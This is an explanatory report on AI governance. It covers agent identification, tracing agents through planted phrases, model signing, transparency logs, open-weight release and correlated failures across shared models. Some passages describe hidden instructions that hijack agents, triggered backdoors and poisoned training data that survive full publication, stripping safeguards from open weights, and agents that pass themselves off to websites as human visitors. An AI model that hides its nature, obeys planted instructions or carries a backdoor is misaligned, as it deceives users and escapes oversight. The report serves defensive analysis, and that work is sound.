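| A stable name and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just the underlying model | 4 |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 |
| Signed requests | 1 |

The researchers found no sign that 21 of the agents tell people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser and use home or local internet addresses, so they look like human visitors. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches something for a user.

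Developers have a commercial reason to disguise their agents, because websites may block agents that identify themselves honestly. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that an agent can compare prices and buy the cheapest product without its user seeing an advertisement. A website funded by advertising may therefore want to block even well-behaved agents.

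Disclosure about safety is also uneven. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information and found all eight only for Anthropic's Claude Code. They found just one each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries were blank. Companies that sell tools for building agents often leave safeguards to their customers, who can't inspect the underlying model.

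### Tracing an agent that doesn't identify itself

Chocron and colleagues propose a method for tracing an agent without its operator's help. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a website's abuse team, puts a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it. For example, the investigator might mention a made-up reference number to a suspicious customer-service agent. The agent passes the message to its model, so the number appears in the logs of the company that hosts the model. The investigator then asks that company to search its logs from a narrow period for the number and find the account that the agent is using.

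A criminal could remove the reference number by programming his agent to reword everything before it reaches the model. To get around this, the investigator can use an unusual combination of subject and tone, which the agent has to pass on to reply sensibly. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, plain phrases worked almost perfectly on agents that weren't trying to hide, and the subtler signals survived attempts to remove them.

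The method works only if the agent is still active and the hosting company keeps logs. An investigator who doesn't know which company hosts the model may have to ask several. The method can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on their own computers.

### Bills of materials

Firms also need to know what is inside the products they use. A bill of materials lists a product's components, with each one's version and supplier and the other components it relies on. For an AI product, it can also list the models and datasets. A hospital's list for an appointment-booking assistant might look like this:

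| Component | Version | How it got into the product |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2.1 | The hospital's supplier chose it |
| Data used to adapt the model | March 2024 | The hospital provided it |
| Remote login program | 9.6 | It came with the operating system |
| XZ Utils | 5.6.1 | Another component needed it |

The backdoor that Andres Freund found in XZ Utils affected versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. A firm with up-to-date component lists for all its products could have searched them for those two versions and known within hours whether any product contained them. A firm without lists had to inspect its machines or ask each supplier, which can take a great deal of work. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a small component of many business programs. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding, according to the federal Cyber Safety Review Board.

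A list of components lets a firm look for those with known flaws, but it does not show flaws that no one has found. The hospital's list would have looked the same the day before Freund's discovery, and nobody would have had reason to worry about it.

A list also has to include components that are loaded by other components. On the affected systems, the login program loaded XZ this way. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to draw up bills of materials from December 2027, but these only have to cover the top level of components, so they could leave out one like XZ.

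AI services are harder to list than ordinary software because the supplier can change them remotely. HubSpot's tool for building business agents, for example, chooses among OpenAI's models automatically, so a firm that uses it may not know which model handled a particular task. Even rough lists from many firms would still help a regulator see how many rely on the same model.

### Signed models

A firm that knows which model it wants must also check that it has the right file, and the publisher can help by signing the model. Software computes a hash of each file, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash. The publisher signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a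 tool for this in April 2025.

Signing protects against substitution. An attacker might break into a download site and replace a model's weights, or take over the name of an abandoned account and publish a different model at the old address. In either case the original publisher's signature would be missing or wrong, though only people who checked would notice.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a criminal can sign a harmful model just as easily. It also can't prove that the weights came from the training data the publisher describes. If someone retrains the model to remove its refusals, the new file has a new hash and no connection to the original signature, unless that person chooses to record where it came from.

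### How a transparency log works

A signature doesn't show whether the signer has secretly signed something else. Website security had this problem with certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and in principle any authority that browsers trust can issue one for any website. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created hundreds of false certificates. Someone used one to spy on Google users in Iran.

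Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which began in 2013. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs, which website owners can search for certificates they never requested. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates without proof of submission, so authorities have a strong reason to comply.

A transparency log is a log in which outsiders can detect any attempt to remove or change an entry. Suppose one contains eight certificates. The operator computes a hash of each, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes, for certificates 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Repeating this step gives two hashes, for 1–4 and 5–8, and then a single hash for the whole log, called the root. The operator signs and publishes the root.

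Someone who has certificate 3 and the signed root can check that the certificate is in the log with only three more hashes:

| Step | Hash supplied by the log | What the checker computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The hash of certificate 3 |
| 2 | Certificate 4 | The hash for 3–4 |
| 3 | Certificates 1–2 | The hash for 1–4 |
| 4 | Certificates 5–8 | The root |

If her result matches the signed root, certificate 3 is in the log. She doesn't need to see the other seven certificates. The number of hashes she needs grows slowly with the size of the log, and is only about 20 for a million entries.

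Suppose the operator secretly replaces certificate 3. Its hash changes, which changes the hash for 3–4, then the one for 1–4, and finally the root. If the operator keeps the old root, the replacement will fail the check. If he signs a new root, anyone who saved the old one has two different signed roots for the same eight entries, which proves he cheated. To avoid this, he would need a false certificate with the same hash as the real one, and nobody knows how to make one with modern hash functions.

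An honest operator can still add certificates. If the log grows from 8 entries to 16, the new root combines the old root with a hash for entries 9–16. The operator can supply that one hash to prove the first 8 entries haven't changed. A dishonest operator could still show different roots to different people, so people who check the log need to compare the roots they receive.

### What Certificate Transparency has caught

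In September 2015, Google discovered from Certificate Transparency logs that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec said its staff had created 23 certificates for testing. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 for 76 registered domains and 2,458 for unregistered ones. After further failures, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether in 2018. The logs provided evidence that Symantec couldn't dispute, and Google could enforce a penalty because it controlled a popular browser.

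The logs help only if someone reads them carefully. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025 because its alerts had missed them. Fina said it had created them for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse.

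Companies want to build similar logs for agents. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, is promoting a register that links each agent to its owner's domain. Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS* reports that GoDaddy wants websites to base trust on open, checkable evidence rather than one company's private reputation scores. GoDaddy and HOL, its partner in a related proposal, would regularly publish the root of a log that records when owners register, change or withdraw agents. Outsiders could then check an agent's history without trusting the register's operator, but only if the agent's owner had registered it.

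### A log of model releases

If frontier developers had to log a hash of each model they released, along with its system card and the safety framework in force at the time, the log could prove that a document existed by a certain date and that the company hadn't edited it since. It could also show whether an evaluator had tested the version that the company released. The UK's AI Security Institute had no way to make this kind of check for GPT-5.5, whose final version it couldn't properly test. But the evaluator would need to compute the hash from the model's weights, which companies with closed models rarely share, or trust someone inside the company to do it.

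A log could not prove that a model was safe or that its system card was accurate. It also could not prove that a chatbot was running the logged model, since users see only the answers. And it would leave out any model a company kept to itself, such as the unreleased one involved in the July attack.

Certificate Transparency works largely because browsers reject certificates that aren't in its logs. No one has the same power over AI models. Cloud companies and government buyers could refuse to use unlogged models, which would put pressure on commercial developers. Their refusal would have little effect on someone who had already downloaded a model to a personal computer.

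### Surveillance, targets and unregistered agents

Tracing agents can mean tracing the people who use them. Flanagan describes a woman who asks an agent for a flight that suits her medical condition, stays under a set price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. A record of that request reveals much more about her than a record of a visit to an airline's website. If several services receive the same identifier, they could combine what they know about her, much as advertisers do with tracking cookies.

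The investigative method that Chocron and colleagues propose carries a similar danger. A government could place a phrase on a protest group's website and ask AI companies whose agents had read it. Under their proposal, companies would answer only authorised requests with a legitimate basis and would record each request for audit. These rules protect users only where courts or auditors can enforce them.

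Services often don't need to know who an agent's user is. Flanagan notes that a website can check whether an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold users' names and release them only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This would be much less intrusive than a public register, though a breach of the intermediary would expose all the names.

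Records of agents can also help attackers choose targets. A leaked log might reveal which agents handle large payments and which websites they visit, and an attacker could then plant malicious instructions on those sites. Bills of materials show which products contain old components with known flaws. Attackers can often work this out for software they can buy, but not for a bank's internal systems, so the bank has good reason to show its bill of materials to regulators and keep it from the public. Even certificate logs have this drawback, since attackers can read the names of new websites before the owners have finished securing them.

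The people most worth tracing are the least likely to register their agents. A criminal can run an open-weight model on his own computers and give his agent no identifier. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should support identifiers, but accepts that collecting information from many small users who run their own models would be hard. Cloud companies might notice someone running thousands of agents on rented machines, but not a few agents on a home computer.

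Websites could turn away every agent without an identifier, but honest people who run their own agents would have to use an approved company's agent or lose access. The approved companies would gain power over everyone else. Agents that imitate human visitors might still get in. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials, mainly for services where an agent could do serious harm, such as large payments or contacting people. Other services could let unidentified agents in but limit how fast they work.

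Within those limits, identifiers should help most with accidents, because an honest operator will usually want to know when their agent has gone wrong. Small operators would need a cheap way to take part. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free certificates, as a model for issuing identifiers to people who run their own agents.

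## Publishing model weights, data and training code

Anyone can run an unregistered agent at home if a developer has published the weights of a suitable model. Publishing weights reveals more than a system card or an audit report does, because outsiders receive the model itself. Attackers receive it too, and the developer can't take it back. Supporters expect the benefits to outweigh these risks, partly because openness has often worked well for software.

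### Weights, data and pipeline

A developer can publish a model's weights, its training data or its training pipeline. The data are the text, images and other material that the model learned from. The pipeline is the code that prepared the data and trained and tested the model, along with its settings and documentation. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, sort current models by which of these their developers release:

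| What the developer publishes | Example | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | DeepSeek V4 (China) | Run, test and alter the model |
| Weights and data | Jupiter-N-120B (UK) | Also search the data, for instance for test questions |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) | Run, test and alter the model, and review the code behind it |
| All three | Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | All of the above, and try to repeat the training |

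They found no notable model whose developer publishes the data or the pipeline but keeps the weights secret.

These labels can overstate how open a model is. Locai Labs built Jupiter-N on an Nvidia model whose own training data is only partly public. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the data, and those pages can change or disappear. Even the model described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) was trained partly on answers that other models had written. A model can pick up traits from the model that wrote its training data, so a fully open model may inherit a bias from a closed one.

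Publishing training data also exposes developers to lawsuits, because anyone can search it for copyrighted books or personal details. Some developers have responded by releasing less, which makes fully open models rarer. These models may also be weaker, because owners of high-quality private data seldom agree to its publication.

### Four differences from open-source software

Zingg and colleagues argue that the comparison with open-source software fails in four ways.

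Nobody can exactly repeat the training of a large model. Users of an open-source program can often rebuild it from the published code and check that the result matches their copy bit for bit. Retraining a frontier model costs far more than almost anyone can afford, and it would produce slightly different weights anyway. Computers round the results of most calculations, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With rounding to three significant figures, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies accumulate during training.

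Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, where a programmer can usually fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update. Cheap ways of correcting a model are unreliable and sometimes only hide the unwanted behaviour. Retraining from scratch is more dependable but too expensive to do for every flaw. A company with a closed model can at least add a filter for all its users while it works on a better solution. But people who have downloaded an open model may never hear about a correction, or may have altered their copy so much that the correction no longer works. In terms of Anderson's argument about software, openness speeds up attack much more than repair.

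A repair may also fail to protect the people in danger. A hospital that updates its software makes itself safer. But if someone uses a model to help make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model, and the person making the weapon has no reason to install a safer version, however many honest users do. This problem applies to deliberate misuse. By contrast, if a web page can trick a shopping agent into overpaying, the agent's owner is the victim and will want the repair.

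Finally, people can't read weights as they read code. Programmers write code partly for other programmers, whereas weights are billions of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. People can read the training data, but there is too much of it to inspect closely, and nobody can reliably predict from it how the model will behave. This also hampers attackers, because someone who poisons the data can't be sure of the effect.

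Zingg and colleagues base their argument on a review of others' research. They haven't measured how much risk each kind of openness adds, and they call for others to do so. Better tools could make training easier to repeat and weights easier to interpret. The point about victims will probably stay valid longer, since it depends on who gets hurt, not on the state of the technology.

### Four kinds of adversary

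Openness does the most harm when the threat is people attacking a finished model through its inputs. Some want help the model is meant to refuse, and others hide instructions on a web page to hijack someone else's agent. With the weights, they can develop attacks in private, some of which also work on other models, including unrelated ones. The training data can show them where a model's safety training is thinnest. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Researchers use the same access to find weaknesses first, but Zingg and colleagues think attackers gain more because repairs are slow and attackers can keep using the old version.

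Publishing a model's weights, data and training code has mixed effects on the risk of tampering by outsiders. An attacker might post poisoned text where developers are likely to collect it, and if a developer publishes the rules of its data filter, the attacker can write text that passes. An attacker might also offer a doctored copy of a popular model under its original name. A closed model can't be copied this way, but users of an open model have to check the publisher's signature to be sure they have the right file. However, publishing the pipeline also lets reviewers look for malicious code, which people have found in files that accompany models on Hugging Face.

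Openness helps a little against a malicious employee. An engineer could skew a model by changing which data it is trained on or in what order, and outsiders who can read the code that controls this may notice. They are less likely to notice a few poisoned documents in the data. The company's own reviewers have the same material and can also question the engineer, so publication adds a second check to their review.

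Openness is more useful against a dishonest developer, though less useful than it is in software. A company that runs a closed model can replace it without telling customers, but someone who runs downloaded weights knows that the model hasn't changed since she tested it. If the data is public, she can also check whether the developer trained the model on the questions used to test it. However, she can't check whether the weights came from that data.

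### Why a backdoor can survive full publication

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase, and then does what an attacker wants. For example, a coding model might add a security flaw to its programs only when a certain bank's name appears.

If an attacker planted 100 poisoned documents in a published collection of 500 million, reviewers who read 100,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Software can scan the whole collection, but someone has to specify what it should look for. The harmful text doesn't need to appear word for word in the training data, and an attacker can hide a capability in encrypted form until the trigger unlocks it.

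Examining the finished model doesn't rule out tampering either. Existing scanners can find some backdoors but often miss poisoning that needs no trigger. Theorists have also proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that outsiders can't detect even with full access to the weights, so a clean scan can't guarantee safety. The proof doesn't show that any released model contains such a backdoor. A theoretical proposal would wrap a model in a layer that removes certain backdoors without first finding them.

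Even if reviewers find a poisoned document, they may not be able to tell who wrote it. The developer can say that it collected the document from the internet in good faith, and this may be true. A dishonest developer could also avoid discovery by publishing a clean dataset and training the model on a different one.

### Proofs of training

Several groups are working on ways to prove which data and code produced a model. In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps records from training so that a checker can repeat parts of it. The repeated parts normally won't match exactly, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and these may be enough to conceal a backdoor. With zero-knowledge proofs, the developer could prove mathematically that it followed the stated procedure without revealing the data, but these proofs currently require too much computation to be practical.

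The most thorough demonstration so far is Open-1B, a small language model from the company Gensyn. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, made its training exactly repeatable by fixing the order of every sum and every piece of data. A given step produces identical results on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors and Apple computers. An auditor can check one step as follows:

1. She downloads the training data, the code and a saved version of the model from an earlier point in its training.
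2. She repeats the step on her own computer.
3. She compares a hash of the result with the one Gensyn published for that step.

Training took 80,957 steps, too many for one ordinary computer to repeat, so Gensyn wants many auditors to divide them up. Together, the auditors would need to check nearly every step. If a developer had secretly used other data in 10 steps, auditors who checked a random 1% of steps would have about a 10% chance of catching it.

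Exact repeatability made the training about five times slower. Open-1B has 1.6 billion parameters (individual weights), and Donaghy and colleagues trained it on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, which does better on standard tests. The method has progressed quickly, though. In 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reported exact repetition across three kinds of Nvidia chip for models with only 23 million and 117 million parameters. Zingg and colleagues judge that the method can't yet handle frontier models.

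A complete audit would prove that Gensyn trained Open-1B on the published data, but not that the data was free of poisoning or bias. Gensyn also says the software that makes the training steps repeatable is proprietary, so auditors may have to rely on a tool from the company they are checking.

Attested training is less work to check. The training runs inside a protected part of a chip, which signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the model's developer. Researchers have shown that this works for small models and for adapting existing ones. The public can fully check the record only if they have the weights, data and code to compare with it. If the method becomes practical for large models, publishing all three will be much more useful than it is today.

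### What open weights make possible

Most benefits of open weights don't depend on proof of how a developer trained the model. Some safety research is impossible without access to the weights. To find out why a model refuses a request, researchers have to examine its internal workings, which commercial chat services don't show. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Closed services may also block the harmful output that a researcher is trying to study.

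Access to the inside of models has produced useful findings:

- Further training usually leaves a model's underlying abilities in place and adds a thin layer on top. Jain and colleagues described this in 2023, and it implies that a model that refuses to give dangerous information may still contain it.
- Models seem to use much the same internal mechanism to refuse requests in different languages, but they separate harmful requests from harmless ones less reliably outside English.
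- Adjusting a model's internal representations can make it more truthful. François and colleagues cite an improvement of 18% on a standard test.

Developers of closed models also benefit from this work. According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers learned much of what they know about the weaknesses of language models from open models, then applied it to closed ones.

Open weights also make independent checking easier. Unlike OpenAI's embedded assessors, anyone who downloads a model can test it for as long as they like and publish everything they find. A closed developer can give auditors its weights, data and code in confidence, which may be enough for a regulator. But the company or a law still determines who has access. Confidential auditors also can't prove that the weights came from the data they saw.

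Defenders can run open models on their own computers. A hospital investigating a break-in may not be allowed to send patient records to an AI company, and a closed model may refuse to analyse malicious software. With an open model, the hospital's security staff can search the records on site and adapt the model to their own systems. This would matter most to the many organisations that didn't get early access to Claude Mythos Preview. But running an open model requires skilled staff and suitable hardware, which a small clinic may lack.

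Open weights also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. In 2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A foreign company that relied on those models risked suddenly losing access, whereas nobody can remotely withdraw an open model that the company has already downloaded. Several companies can also host the same open model and compete on price. But a country that can't train its own models still relies on foreign developers for new ones.

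Publishing weights also makes it harder to find out how a model is used, because the developer usually can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer therefore can't trace a harmful use to its source. It also can't make sure that users keep the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated.

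### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should estimate its marginal risk compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies hadn't clearly done this. Their test has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Here is how they might apply to a hypothetical open model that is about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview:

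| Step | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal gang uses the model to find and exploit flaws in hospital software |
| Assess the risk that already exists | The gang has ordinary hacking tools, weaker open models, and closed models that may refuse to help |
| Assess existing defences | Software makers issue patches, and AI companies close suspicious accounts |
| Estimate what the release adds | The gang can use the model without anyone monitoring it or cutting it off |
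| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Large companies can patch quickly, but volunteer maintainers and hospitals with old equipment can't |
| State what is uncertain | Nobody knows how many gangs could run the model, or how much it would help defenders |

How much the release adds depends on what people can already download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag on an index that combines many tests of ability. The average gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

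The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a visual test about assembling furniture. None of these figures measures hacking in particular.

Even so, a delay of this length gives defenders little time. A four-month lag from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 would end in early August, and an eight-month lag in early December. Hundreds of the flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had reported by late May still had no known patch in November. If open models match Mythos Preview at hacking after the average lag, attackers could use them unmonitored to find such flaws before maintainers have fixed them.

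The lag between closed and open models also gives supporters of openness a reasonable argument. By the time an open model reaches a given level of ability, people have usually been using similar closed models for months. If serious misuse of those models has been rare despite many attempts, that is some evidence that an open release would add little risk. The evidence is weaker if monitoring prevented the misuse, because the open model won't have that monitoring. The argument also relies on companies reporting the misuse they see.

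Biological weapons need a separate assessment because a software update cannot remove a new pathogen. Practical guidance that otherwise requires an expert in person could add much more risk than textbook facts.

The test can also miss a gradual rise in risk. Suppose each of ten releases makes an attack possible for 10% more people. Each release would look minor, but together they would multiply the number of people able to carry out the attack by about 2.6. Developers therefore need to compare a new model with the situation some years ago as well as with last month's releases. This is harder for a single company when its rivals are publishing too.

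Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024, when models were much less capable, and expected the risks to change, so the lack of evidence they found then doesn't show that a release is safe now. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They accept that developers should set a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for an open release, because they can't add controls after release, even though Z.AI would have to observe this limit itself.

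Their framework has gaps. It leaves out loss of control and systemic risk because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse. Yet they also warn that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to many products, which comes close to the usual meaning of systemic risk. They note that the largest open models need a lot of computing power, so well-resourced attackers are the most likely to misuse them. This requirement offers some protection against amateurs, at least until smaller models catch up or a careless hosting company rents out access.

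A developer can't undo the open release of a model, but can still open a closed model later. If the evidence is unclear, waiting a few months means researchers and businesses miss some of the benefits, but it reduces the risk of a permanent mistake. Waiting therefore makes most sense for a model that would be the first of its kind.

### Safeguards that survive release

A developer can make a release less dangerous by preventing the model from learning certain things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with information about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with the relevant documents removed.

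The filter had two stages. A simple program first looked for suspicious terms, such as the names of pathogens, and passed more than 90% of the documents without further review. A small AI model could then read the flagged documents and decide which to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, about 8% of the main collection.

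The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, scoring no better than chance on one form of the test. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, and largely failed. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless text could also weaken those earlier safeguards, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

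This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive the release of weights, but the protection is limited. The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms. They think attackers would find it harder to get suitable text than to pay for computing. The material used in this research, most of it fairly harmless, cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create. A hostile government could afford that and probably already employs biologists.

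A model without dangerous knowledge can still use information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. This is less worrying if the passage is easy to find, since an attacker who has it may not need the model, than if an attacker has many technical papers and needs help to understand them. Adding a second safeguard helped, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks.

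The experiment also used fairly small models, trained on less text than competing ones, and measured their knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions. Larger models may work out missing facts from the remaining data. Nobody yet knows whether the result holds for models near the frontier.

Filtering training data works better for removing specialised knowledge than for preventing general behaviour. Models trained without abusive text don't reliably resist attempts to make them abusive, perhaps because abuse requires no specialised knowledge. Hacking knowledge may be difficult to filter because much of it also helps programmers write or repair software, so a strict filter would probably make the model worse at ordinary coding.

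A developer that filters its training data can't safely publish everything about the filtering. The exact filtering rules would help an attacker write poisoned text that passes the filter, and the removed documents would help anyone who wanted to teach the model what it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed. Other developers could do the same, and also publish the data their models learned from so that outsiders can check that the filter worked. They would have to decide what to remove before training begins, when they can only guess how capable the model will be.

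## Failures that spread through shared models

When a developer decides what to filter out of its training data, the decision affects everyone who later builds on the model. A flaw that survives training can therefore reach many organisations at once. Organisations that know they share a model can prepare for its failure, but that knowledge alone won't stop the flaw from reaching them.

### One hundred firms

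Suppose 100 firms depend on AI models, and each firm has a 1% chance that its model will fail in a given year. They might use 100 separate models that fail independently, share a single model, or split evenly between two unrelated models:

| | Separate models | One shared model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 63% | 1% | 2% |
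| Chance that at least five fail | 0.3% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1% | 0.01% |

When firms use separate models, some firm fails in most years, but the others can usually help, as neighbouring hospitals do when they take in patients. If the firms all share one model, none of them fails in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year they all fail at once. The long periods without failures also make sharing a model look safer than it is.

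Suppose a regulator publishes a complete map showing that all 100 firms use the same model. The chance that they all fail together is still 1%. If 50 firms respond by moving to the second model, that chance falls to 0.01%, though the expected number of failures stays at one. If instead 80 firms train their staff to work without the model, a model failure stops only 20 firms, and the expected number falls to 0.2.

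A firm has little incentive to switch models, because it pays for the move and still faces a 1% risk, while most of the benefit goes to others. A fallback is easier to justify because it protects the firm that pays for it.

Most firms would have some risks of their own and some that they share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) takes this distinction from finance and applies it to AI agents. If half of each firm's 1% risk came from a shared model, the chance of a joint failure would stay at about 0.5% no matter how many firms there were. The paper argues that detection and redundancy reduce only the risk that firms don't share. Its figures are illustrative, and the claim about redundancy holds for a second copy of the same model but not for a fallback that uses no AI.

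### When a better algorithm makes hiring worse

Sharing a model can do harm even if the model never fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagined two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

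In one version of their model, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to an employer. Each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking 2 times less likely for a recruiter and 2.2 times less likely for the algorithm. The recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The average value of a firm's hire works out as follows:

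| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its recruiter** | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm makes a better hire with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. They end up with 1.239 each, slightly less than the 1.241 they would have had with recruiters. If the algorithm overrates a poor candidate, the firm that hires second relies on the same mistaken rating, whereas a second recruiter would have judged the candidate independently.

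The loss in this example is tiny. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another in which it is about 4%, and they also found conditions under which sharing an algorithm does no harm or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in the hiring markets it models, monoculture (many decision-makers relying on one algorithm) doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. A rare joint failure is probably a bigger danger than a small daily loss.

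The hiring model still shows a limit of transparency. In the model, both firms already know how accurate the algorithm and the recruiters are, so more disclosure would change nothing. The firms would instead need an agreement to keep using their recruiters, and each would be tempted to break it.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Using different models protects firms only if those models fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and the other from 349. It measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

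In the smaller collection, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the 33% they would reach by choosing at random among the wrong answers. In the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in over 99% of the cases where both were wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

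*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Trusting the most common answer from several chatbots may therefore be less accurate than asking only the best one.

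Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure doesn't measure unfairness by itself.

In a second simulation, each firm had one post to fill. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared a model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. The firms did best with the latest models, which were more accurate but also made more similar errors. Variety among models is therefore not always worth a loss of accuracy. The researchers tested only multiple-choice questions and numerical scores for CVs, which may not represent how models fail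 in longer tasks.

Correlated errors also weaken some kinds of checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and so overrated models less accurate than itself. A company that uses a second model to check the first may therefore catch far fewer errors than it expects.

The usual disclosures don't show whether models fail on the same questions. Two models whose system cards each report 90% accuracy on the same test could have no errors in common, or could both miss the same 10% of questions. Measuring the overlap requires comparing their answers question by question. Kim and colleagues point out that public leaderboards often already have the data and could track these correlations continuously. This form of transparency would take little extra work, and it would help a hospital choose a backup model, for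 example, without helping an attacker much.

### Flaws and suppliers in common

Models can also share weaknesses that attackers exploit. Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's answers. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the larger model's exploitable flaws can pass to every model distilled from it. Ordinary security tests examine one model at a time, so they can't show whether a group of models shares one weakness or has many different ones. The paper proposes testing the group together.

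A customer may not know that its suppliers build on the same underlying model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of several insurers whose software misreads the same type of building. Buying from different vendors doesn't help if they all use the same model. A list of components would reveal the shared model, but the insurer would still have to find a vendor that uses a different one.

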